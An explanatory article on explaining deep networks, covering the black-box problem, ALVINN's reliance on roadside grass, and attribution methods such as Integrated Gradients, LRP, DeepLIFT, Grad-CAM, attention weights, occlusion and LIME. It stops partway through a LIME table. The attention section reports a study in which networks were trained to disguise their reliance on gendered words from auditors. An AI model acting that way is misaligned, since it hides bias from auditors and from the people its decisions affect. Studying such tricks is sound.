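# Feature importance, decision paths and contrastive explanations for deep neural networks, and the black box problem

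## What makes a deep network a black box

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output, such as a label or a decision, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers choose the number of layers and how they connect, but they do not write the rules the network applies. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network over many examples until its outputs are right. The resulting network often works very well, but often nobody, including its makers, can explain why it produced a particular output. People call such a network a black box because they can observe its outputs but cannot follow the reasons for them, even when every number inside it is visible. Explainable AI, or interpretability research, tries to supply those reasons. Three of its main approaches are feature importance, decision-path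 tracing and contrastive explanation.

### From inputs to an output

A network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. This function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first layer works on the input features, such as pixels, words, or the columns of a table. Each later layer works on the results of the layer before it. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

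Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU between its layers, a deep network would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Anyone could then read from the weights how much each input counts. ReLU's bend at zero lets a network compute far more complicated functions, but it also lets the effect of one input depend on the values of all the others, which makes outputs hard to explain.

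A network with two inputs and one hidden neuron already has this property:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x₁ − x₂)

The network can be read as a toy loan model. The inputs x₁ and x₂ could be an applicant's income and savings, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model approves the loan when f is at least 0.5. The hidden neuron has weights of −2 and −1 and a bias of 1, and the output layer subtracts the neuron's output from 1. The calculations for the four applicants whose inputs are each 0 or 1 are as follows.

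| x₁ | x₂ | 1 − 2x₁ − x₂ | After ReLU | f | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | approve |

A network that chooses among several classes outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each class. To get probabilities, the program raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" become about 88% and 12%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to both would not change them.

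Many explanation methods start from the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per input feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. For a loan applicant with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.1, the output f is 0.3. Raising x₁ to 0.11 raises f to 0.32, a slope of 2, while raising x₂ to 0.11 raises f to 0.31, a slope of 1. The gradient at that point is therefore (2, 1), but it may be different at another point. Training also uses gradients, but of the network's error with respect to its weights. An algorithm called back-propagation computes how the error would change with each weight, and the training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

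### Visible numbers, missing reasons

Anyone who has a network's file can print every weight and record what every neuron does on any input. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) treat such networks as a test case for brain science. Neuroscientists hope one day to record a whole neural circuit in full detail, and for an artificial network the wiring, the activity of each neuron, the learning rule and the complete training history are already available. Yet Gao and Ganguli write that "a meaningful understanding of how these networks work still eludes us".

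Gao and Ganguli took their standard of understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman, by which people understand a theory if they can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Engineers, for example, can say a lot about how a fluid will flow before running a simulation. If running a network is the only way to find out what it will do, then nobody understands it in Feynman's sense, no matter how many people have copies of its weights. Gao and Ganguli could point to some general results, such as how the complexity of what a network computes grows with its depth, but these do not explain any single decision.

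*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) draws a parallel with the MOS 6502, an old microprocessor with roughly 3,510 transistors. Enthusiasts have mapped all its connections and checked the map in simulation. Researchers then applied the standard tools of neuroscience to the chip, including lesion maps, which record what stops working when one part fails. They found dependencies between transistors but never the chip's functional blocks, such as its arithmetic unit and instruction decoder. The case shows that a complete wiring diagram and sensible-looking experiments can fail to produce the description a person wants. It does not prove that a complex circuit is beyond understanding, since engineers designed this chip and understand it.

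In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell divided the causes of opacity into three types. The first is secrecy. A lender, for example, may refuse to disclose its model, and disclosure would solve the problem. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code, which could be solved by teaching them or hiring an expert. The third is a mismatch between computation that runs in a great many dimensions at once and the way people reason. Publishing the weights does not remove this mismatch, and experts face it as much as anyone else.

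### The vehicle that steered by the grass

An early case shows the mismatch without the other two causes. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to drive a Humvee by having it imitate his own steering for a few minutes at a time. As Pomerleau recalls in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a 2016 article by the journalist Davide Castelvecchi, the system drove well until one day the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved, and he grabbed the wheel just in time. He did not know why it had swerved, even though he had built the system himself, so neither secrecy nor a lack of expertise could explain the problem.

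The network was also not large. Alex Waibel counts 3,994 weights in his lecture *ALVINN*, named after Pomerleau's system. Each of the four hidden neurons has 961 weights, one for each pixel of the 30-by-32 camera image and one for a bias. Each of the 30 outputs, which represent steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, has five weights, one for each hidden neuron and one for a bias.

Pomerleau (1992) gives the cause in his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*. He had trained the network on less than two miles of highway, all of it with grass on the left. In the camera image, the grass formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The triangle grew as the vehicle drifted left, so its size was an excellent guide to how sharply to turn right. On a bridge, a concrete barrier replaced the grass. Pomerleau measured the effect on 180 test images, 32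 of which had a guardrail on the left. The average steering error on those 32 was more than double the average for the whole set.

According to the magazine article, the discovery came from long testing with different images. The thesis also has pictures of the weights that show each hidden neuron's connections as light and dark squares laid out like the camera image. In all four pictures, the heavy weights are in the upper corners, while the centre and bottom, where most of the road is, have little weight.

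Knowing why the network failed mattered for fixing it. A common remedy for a network that depends on quirks of its training data is to add random speckle to the training images. When Pomerleau tried this, the steering got worse, because the speckle obscured the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass intact. He then added artificial shapes that imitated guardrails and passing cars, after which the error on guardrail images no longer differed significantly from the error on the rest.

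Pomerleau concluded that neural networks "are not just black boxes", and he had a fair case for his own network. But even there, the weights of some hidden neurons formed an obvious pattern without revealing what the neurons did, so he developed a further technique called sensitivity analysis. He showed the network roads at systematically varied positions and angles, recorded how strongly a hidden neuron responded, and multiplied the response by the neuron's weight to the correct steering output. In one network, two of the four hidden neurons seemed to work against the correct output on almost every road. When Pomerleau measured their effect on a wrong output, he found that they were suppressing the wrong steering directions. The technique needs an input that the experimenter can vary smoothly along a few meaningful dimensions, such as a road's position and angle. He expected speech and handwriting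 to be harder, and large networks today have billions of weights where his had a few thousand. In 2026, researchers still dispute how far anyone can interpret the individual neurons of such networks.

Good test scores would not have revealed that ALVINN relied on the grass. It drove well for its time, with a record run of 21.2 miles on a highway open to other traffic. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) distinguish *what* a model predicts from *how* it does so, meaning the cues it uses. Their example is a program that recognises cars by the highway in the background. If the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, this program can score as well as one that uses the shape of the car. Other methods are needed to identify the cue because, as they point out, examples of inputs and correct answers may not contain enough information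 to show which one a model uses.

### Explanations after the fact

One way to avoid the difficulty is to use a model that people can follow directly. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person could work through every calculation from the input and the model's numbers in reasonable time. The toy loan model easily meets this standard. Size matters more than type, so a compact neural network can be simulatable when a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules is not. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) also says that a model's type alone does not determine whether it is simulatable.

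The term "algorithmic transparency" is used in two ways. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) distinguishes it from simulatability and requires only that the mathematics from input to output be open to scrutiny. A deep network with published weights meets that definition, though this does not explain why it refused someone a loan. Lipton uses the term to mean that training can be proved to settle on a single solution, which is not the case for deep networks.

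A model too large to follow can instead be explained post hoc, by a separate method applied after training. Lipton points out that people explain their own decisions this way all the time, and others find their reasons useful without supposing that they describe how the brain works. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, told Scientific American that scientists should worry less about the black box, since everyone relies on a brain without knowing how it works. The comparison supports the view that post hoc explanations can be useful, but it doesn't show that they are true, since people's stated reasons are not always true.

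Post hoc explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output for one input, and a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. For Pomerleau's network, a local explanation could be "It swerved here because a barrier stood where the grass usually is", and a global one could be "It steers by the size of the dark patch in the upper left corner". Generalising from a local explanation is risky, because a network may compute its output quite differently for another input.

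### Accurate or only convincing

When the European Union was preparing to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, Lipton asked how anyone could prove such an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing". Researchers now distinguish between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the network computed, and plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that many researchers conflated the two or did not state which one they were evaluating.

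A developer can easily produce plausible explanations by training a second program on explanations that people have written and attaching it to the network, but these fluent explanations are not guaranteed to reflect the network's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may then be the worst possible outcome, worse than one nobody believes.

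Usefulness does not settle the matter either, and their argument for this is a neat one. Imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. When the answer is correct it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about which words the model used. (How the system could know that its answer is wrong is beside the point; any correlation between good looks and correct answers will do.)

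For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one. Checking whether the explanation matches the reasons a person would give is no better, because the network may have used bad reasons. A heatmap of Pomerleau's camera image that highlighted the lane markings would have looked sensible, while the faithful one, highlighting a corner of grass, would have looked like a fault in the explanation method. Another of their papers, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), even calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

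Jacovi and Goldberg proposed judging a method's faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, rather than demanding that it be perfect. An explanation simple enough for people to understand must leave something out, so there will always be inputs on which it is wrong. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the degree of faithfulness. According to the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, they still rely on indirect proxies that depend on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary from one task or model to the next.

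### Three requests and an objection

In the toy loan model, every number is known and a person can do all the arithmetic by hand, but the table of values does not directly answer the questions people may ask about a decision. An applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 gets the loan and may ask how much each input contributed to the approval, which is a request for feature importance. An auditor may ask what route the computation took from the application to the approval, which decision-path tracing tries to describe as a sequence of tests, neurons or internal steps. An applicant with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 is more likely to ask why the model refused the loan rather than approving it. This calls for a contrastive explanation, which cites what made the difference. Techniques for answering these questions give conflicting results even for a network this small.

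Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to relying on any of these answers when the stakes are high. She argues that anyone making a decision that could deny someone a loan or their liberty should use a model that people can follow from the start.

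## Feature importance from gradients and activations

Feature-importance methods explain an output by dividing the credit for it among the input features. The toy loan model gives a score of 1 to the applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, and a score of 0 to an applicant with no income or savings. An attribution splits that difference between income and savings. Economists know this problem as cost sharing, in which several customers use one project whose cost depends on all their demands together, and they must decide what each should pay. Economists write down axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable division should meet, and work out which divisions meet them, and sometimes only one does.

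Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) brought this approach to neural networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because they did not think experiments could settle which method was right. If a researcher deletes the pixels with the highest scores and the output barely changes, the scores may be wrong, or the network may be behaving oddly because its training data contained no images with holes in them. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated these two causes, so they started from axioms.

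### The slope at one point

The simplest importance score is the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. In a linear model, the weights show how much each pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but it is approximately linear close to any one image, and the gradient gives the weights of that approximation. To draw a saliency map, a program computes the slope of the class's logit for every pixel in one pass of back-propagation, drops the minus signs, and keeps the largest of each pixel's three colour values. The map shows which pixels would affect the score most if they were changed slightly.

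Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to find objects in an image-recognition competition. Their error rate on the test images was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had learned only from labels, not marked object positions. This is a good result for locating objects but weak evidence of faithfulness, because a network may rely on something other than the object, as Pomerleau's did on the grass.

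A feature's slope can also differ from its contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a formula that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the person invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000. Multiplying each slope by its input gives these contributions. The method called gradient times input does the same multiplication for a deep network, and estimates how much each input contributes relative to an input of all zeros.

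For the loan applicant with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.1, the gradient is (2, 1) and the products are 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to the output of 0.3. The method fails for the applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The hidden neuron's sum is −2, so its ReLU outputs 0, and a slight change to either input doesn't change that. The gradient is therefore (0, 0), and both products are 0.

This gradient is accurate, since slightly more or less income would not change this applicant's result, but it doesn't show which inputs led to the approval. Researchers call this problem saturation. The inputs have already pushed the output as far as it will go, so the gradient is zero even though the inputs are responsible for the output.

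### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, gets around saturation by starting from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of every feature. A program moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, records the gradient along the way, and multiplies each feature's average slope by the distance the feature has moved. With x′ for the baseline and α for the fraction of the journey completed, the score of feature i is:

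IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the applicant is at (1, 1). At fraction α of the path between them, both inputs equal α and the hidden neuron's sum is 1 − 3α. The neuron is on, with gradient (2, 1), for the first third of the path and off for the rest. The average slopes are therefore 2/3 for income and 1/3 for savings. Since each input changes by 1, these are also the scores.

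In a large network nobody can do the integral by hand, so programs approximate it by adding up the gradient at evenly spaced points. With ten points on the loan model, three fall in the first third, and the scores come out as 0.6 and 0.3. They should add up to 1 but fall 0.1 short, so ten points are too few. A hundred points give 0.66 and 0.33. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000.

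The check works because Integrated Gradients satisfies an axiom called completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues called two other axioms fundamental:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a score other than zero. Plain gradients fail. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 0) takes the loan model from refusal to approval, yet the gradient at (1, 0) is (0, 0).
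- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions, however differently their makers wired them. Gradients pass, because a slope depends only on the function, and Integrated Gradients inherits this.

The most convincing evidence that the scores are useful comes from a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to this network, several atoms in one molecule unexpectedly had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. They inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms, so it could not tell such atoms apart. They also found that a network for classifying questions treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

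### How far the axioms settle the matter

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method in two steps. They first argued that only path methods satisfy four axioms: implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and dummy. A path method adds up gradients along a path, straight or curved, from the baseline to the input. Linearity requires that if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Dummy requires a score of zero for any feature that doesn't affect the function's output. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values.

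Both steps have gaps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) traces the first to a theorem about cost sharing, where extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output, however, can fall as well as rise. Without those restrictions, a path that doubles back on itself also satisfies the axioms, and it can give a feature a negative score even when raising that feature never lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom that rules out such scores, but the axioms still permit any average over paths that do not double back. They also note that other researchers had found a flaw in the second step, since paths other than the straight line can treat interchangeable features equally.

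A year later, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved that several stronger sets of axioms do single out Integrated Gradients. One set applies to single paths that do not double back, and adds to the symmetry condition a requirement that scores stay the same when a feature's units change, say from dollars to euros. The proponents' central idea that axioms can fix a unique division therefore still holds.

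People can still disagree about which axioms an attribution method should satisfy. Consider a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The first number is smaller all along the straight path from baseline to input, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which features could arrive, give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Integrated Gradients credits the number that set the output, while Shapley values reflect the fact that the output would have been 0 if either number had stayed at 0.

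### What counts as absent

Integrated Gradients also leaves the user to choose the baseline, and the choice can change the result completely. These are the scores for the same loan applicant, at (1, 1), from three baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Income counts for twice as much as savings when the baseline is an applicant with neither, and four times as much when the baseline is an applicant with no income and middling savings. When the baseline is (0, 1), an applicant with no income and full savings, both scores are zero, because the hidden neuron's sum starts at zero and only falls, which keeps the gradient at zero all the way. That applicant also gets the maximum output, so there is no difference between the two applicants' outputs to divide between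 income and savings. The scores in each row are correct for their baseline, but a person who sees only the scores cannot tell which baseline was used.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image. The loan baseline (0, 1) does not meet the requirement of a near-zero output. The formula multiplies by the difference between each feature's value and its baseline value, so with a black baseline, any black pixel in the photograph scores zero regardless of how the network uses it. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is a problem if the photograph shows a blackbird. Some practitioners average the results from a black and a white baseline. Others use many training images as baselines and average the results, arguing that an all-black image is unlike anything in the training data.

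A sensible baseline is easier to find in some fields. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, worked with DNA sequences, where they could compare each sequence with the usual frequencies of the four letters or with shuffled copies of itself. They suggest that users ask what they want to measure differences against. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, hold that every study should report its choice of baseline, path and rule for passing credit through the network along with its scores. They hold that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

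### Passing credit backwards

Another family of methods starts at the output and assigns relevance backward through the network, one layer at a time. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presents layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which begins by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to its score. LRP then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to each one's activation times the connecting weight, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. The resulting values show how much of the score itself came from each pixel. LRP needs no baseline image because it measures contributions relative to a score of zero, where the classifier is undecided.

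The rule divides by a neuron's total input, so the shares can become very large when that total is close to zero. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. One adds a small number, ε, to the size of the total, which loses a little relevance at each step. The other handles positive and negative inputs separately and lets the user choose how to weight them.

Biases also receive relevance. For the loan applicant at (1, 1), the hidden neuron sends 0 to the output, so the whole score of 1 comes from the output's bias. The bias receives all the relevance and the inputs get (0, 0). Bach and colleagues allow the user to pass a bias's relevance to the neurons below. Splitting it equally at both layers gives 0.75 for income and 0.25 for savings, which differs from every result so far. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, chiefly that the total relevance should stay the same from layer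 to layer, and say that algorithms with different results may satisfy them.

In networks that use only ReLU, the ε version of LRP is equivalent to gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on a rival method, showed this equivalence for LRP, and Ancona and colleagues proved it for the ε version. LRP in effect replaces the slope of each ReLU with the ratio of its output to its input, and both are 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The ε version therefore has the same trouble with saturation as gradient times input.

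Shrikumar and colleagues designed a rival method, DeepLIFT, to deal with saturation in a single backward pass. Like Integrated Gradients, it explains the difference between the network's output for an input and its output for a reference input. It runs the network on both inputs and compares every neuron's activation. In the loan model, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the hidden neuron's sum from 1 to −2, a change of −3, and its output from 1 to 0, a change of −1. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of these changes, 1/3, in place of the gradient, which is zero at (1, 1). Multiplying back through the weights gives income a contribution of 1 × (−2) × 1/3 × (−1) = 2/3 and savings a contribution of 1/3.

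These scores match those from Integrated Gradients, and Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates that method well. The approximation fails in networks that multiply the outputs of neurons together, as some text networks do, and DeepLIFT's scores may not even add up to the difference in output they are supposed to divide.

DeepLIFT also violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks:

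f₁ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

f₂ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f₁ and f₂ give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both networks the scores 1.5 and −0.5. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f₁ but 2 and −1 for f₂. Sundararajan and colleagues regard such differences as undesirable, since two training runs could produce the same function with different weights. This is right if the aim is to explain the function. But f₁ and f₂ compute their output in different ways, and a faithful explanation would show that difference. A method that satisfies implementation invariance cannot show it, because it must give both networks the same scores.

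When a function outputs the smaller of two numbers, DeepLIFT's basic rule, like Integrated Gradients, gives all the credit to one of them. To fix this, Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats a neuron's positive and negative inputs separately and averages their effects over the order in which they are added. This splits the credit equally between the two numbers. To test the rules, they planted short patterns that two proteins bind to in artificial DNA sequences, and trained a network to recognise, among other things, sequences containing both patterns. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the basic rule sometimes failed to credit one of the patterns, but using RevealCancel in the network's later, fully connected layer corrected this. Because the researchers had planted the patterns, they knew which parts of a sequence should get credit, which experimenters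 rarely know in advance. The test still assumes that the network had learned to use both patterns.

### Coarse maps from a late layer

In image networks, many practitioners use Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016. It gives scores to regions instead of single pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears in each place. Filters in late layers tend to respond to large, meaningful patterns such as faces or wheels. Grad-CAM works on the maps of one such layer, usually the last convolutional one, in four steps:

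1. Compute the gradient of the chosen class's logit with respect to every number in every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over each map, which gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together, position by position.
4. Apply ReLU to remove negative values, and stretch the result to the size of the image.

Suppose one map has a weight of 3 for the class "cat" and another has a weight of −1. Where the first map has the value 2 and the second has 1, the heatmap gets 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Where the first has 0 and the second has 4, the sum is −4, which the heatmap shows as 0. The heatmap shows where in the image the late layer's activations support the class.

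The result is a smooth blob that people find easy to read, partly because it contains so little detail. In ResNet50, an image network, the last maps are only 7 by 7 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Averaging the gradients over a whole map also discards differences between locations, and Grad-CAM often highlights only one of several similar objects in a photograph. The final ReLU removes evidence against the class from the heatmap.

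### Grainy maps and what smoothing costs

A map of raw gradients, by contrast, usually looks like scattered dots. The function a ReLU network computes is made of flat pieces that meet at edges where a neuron switches on or off, and the gradient jumps at each edge. The loan model has one edge, the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 1, where the gradient jumps from (2, 1) to (0, 0). A deep image network has so many edges that two photographs that look identical to a person may have very different gradients.

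In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that the graininess reflects the network's dependence on sharp changes, and sometimes on individual pixels, rather than noise. To test this, they trained otherwise identical networks with rounded versions of ReLU, and found that the gradient maps had less fine grain as the bend became rounder.

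Most people who want cleaner maps use a method such as SmoothGrad instead of retraining the network. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. For example, a loan applicant at (0.35, 0.35) is just past the edge, where the gradient is (0, 0). With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each input, about 41% of the noisy copies fall on the other side of the edge, and the average gradient is roughly (0.82, 0.41). This average is the exact gradient of the loan model blurred by the noise, so the map describes the blurred function, which is a surrogate model.

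Mehrpanah and colleagues compared the amount of fine detail in each method's maps with the amount in the raw gradient, and used the difference as a proxy for the "explanation gap". On a small convolutional network, the raw gradient had a detail score of 0.390. SmoothGrad reduced it to 0.286, a larger gap than for any other method they tried. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM had by far the largest gap, reducing the score from 0.263 to 0.133, while SmoothGrad barely changed it. When they trained the small network with a rounded ReLU, its raw gradient scored 0.202 with no gap, because they did not blur the map afterwards. This option is available only to people who can train the network themselves.

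A small gap on this proxy does not prove that a map is faithful, because two maps can contain equal amounts of fine detail and highlight entirely different pixels. The measure also treats the raw gradient as perfectly faithful by definition. The gradient does accurately describe the effect of tiny changes, but for the loan applicant at (1, 1) it is (0, 0), so a method that correctly credits income with its share of the output would count as departing from the gradient.

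A sharp map can be as misleading as a blurred one. Guided back-propagation passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the neuron was on and the signal is positive. It produces crisp outlines of the object in the photograph, which look convincing because they come from the photograph itself. On the network f₁ above, it gives x₂ a score of zero for every input, even where raising x₂ lowers the output. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, report a proof by other researchers that guided back-propagation and a related method essentially recover the input image and do not reflect how the network decided.

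### Attention weights as importance scores

Many networks that process text have layers with attention. Such a layer computes a set of weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent the words. Sundararajan and colleagues warned early on against treating these weights as measures of each word's importance, because a word can also influence the output by routes that bypass them. If "waste" gets a weight of 0.6 in a film review, for example, it isn't necessarily the main reason the network judged the review negative.

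Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested the idea in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), using recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with an attention layer on top. The attention weights mostly correlated weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. Keeping the rest of the network fixed, Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged. They often found such weights, and argued that if two very different heatmaps go with the same prediction, nobody can present either as the reason for it.

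Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights by hand for one text at a time, whereas a real network has to compute its weights by a single procedure for all texts. They therefore trained whole networks to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. They also tested whether the original weights carried any information by using them in a much simpler model that handles each word separately. This model did better with the original weights than with equal weights or the imitating networks' weights. On some datasets, though, the original network did about as well with its attention fixed at equal weights, so the weights could not explain much there. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false, unless an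 explanation has to be the only one.

The findings of the two papers conflict less than their titles do. Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction often does not depend on the exact weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the learned weights still contain information about which words are useful. Neither result establishes that a single weight reliably measures a word's contribution. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Danish Pruthi and colleagues trained networks to put very little attention on chosen words, such as gendered pronouns, while still relying on those words to make predictions. An auditor who checked only the attention weights would have concluded that a biased network was unbiased.

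Goro Kobayashi and colleagues identified a more basic problem in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). Attention multiplies each weight by a vector, so a word's contribution depends on the size of both. In BERT, a widely used language model, they found that the separator marks between sentences often get large weights but have very small vectors, so they contribute little. Multiplying the weight by the vector gives a better measure of what passes through an attention layer. In a network with many layers, however, the vector at a word's position already contains information from other words, so even a correct score for that position does not measure the contribution of the word alone.

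## Feature importance from removing inputs

A simple way to find out whether an input feature mattered is to remove it, run the network again and see how much the output changes. This is simpler than using gradients, relevance scores or attention weights, which come from inside the network. People who favour this approach hold that a feature's importance is the difference it makes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, connect this idea with the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance.

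This comparison doesn't require access to the model's weights. A bank that rents a credit model from a supplier can submit the same application twice, once with the savings blanked out, and compare the scores. The procedure works equally well for a neural network, a decision tree or any other model. Covert and colleagues found 26 published methods that rely on it and describe each by three choices: how it removes features, what it measures (such as one output, or the error over a whole dataset), and how it turns the measurements into importance scores.

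### Covering one part at a time

Occlusion removes one feature, or one small region, and leaves everything else in place. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the network's output at each position to find out whether the network recognised the object or relied on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

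In another of their photographs, the strongest late feature map responded to the text on a car, but covering the wheel reduced the probability of the correct class the most. Looking only at the strongest activation would therefore have missed the part that most affected the output.

The size of the square affects the result. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

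Occlusion has more trouble with inputs that can substitute for each other. For the loan applicant at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, setting income to 0 leaves the output at 1 because savings alone are enough for approval. Setting savings to 0 instead also leaves it at 1. Occlusion therefore scores both inputs 0, although together they raised the output from 0 to 1. Both measurements are accurate, but features have to be removed in combination to show that the applicant needed at least one of them.

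### A simple model fitted around one input

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes many random combinations of features and fits a surrogate model to the results. For a photograph, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image and turn a random selection of patches grey in each. A mask, a list of ones and zeros, records which patches remain.
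3. Run the network on every copy and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from the mask, using only a few patches, such as ten. Its coefficients are the scores.

The fit minimises the sum, over all copies z, of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]². Here f(z) is the network's output for the copy, g(z′) is the surrogate's prediction from the mask, and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is the weight of a copy at distance D from the original. The user chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.

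The loan model has only four possible masks. If all four have equal weight, the best-fitting surrogate starts at 0.25 and adds 0.5 for each input that remains:

| Income | Savings | Loan model's output | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 1 | 1.25 |
| kept | removed | 1 | 0.75 |
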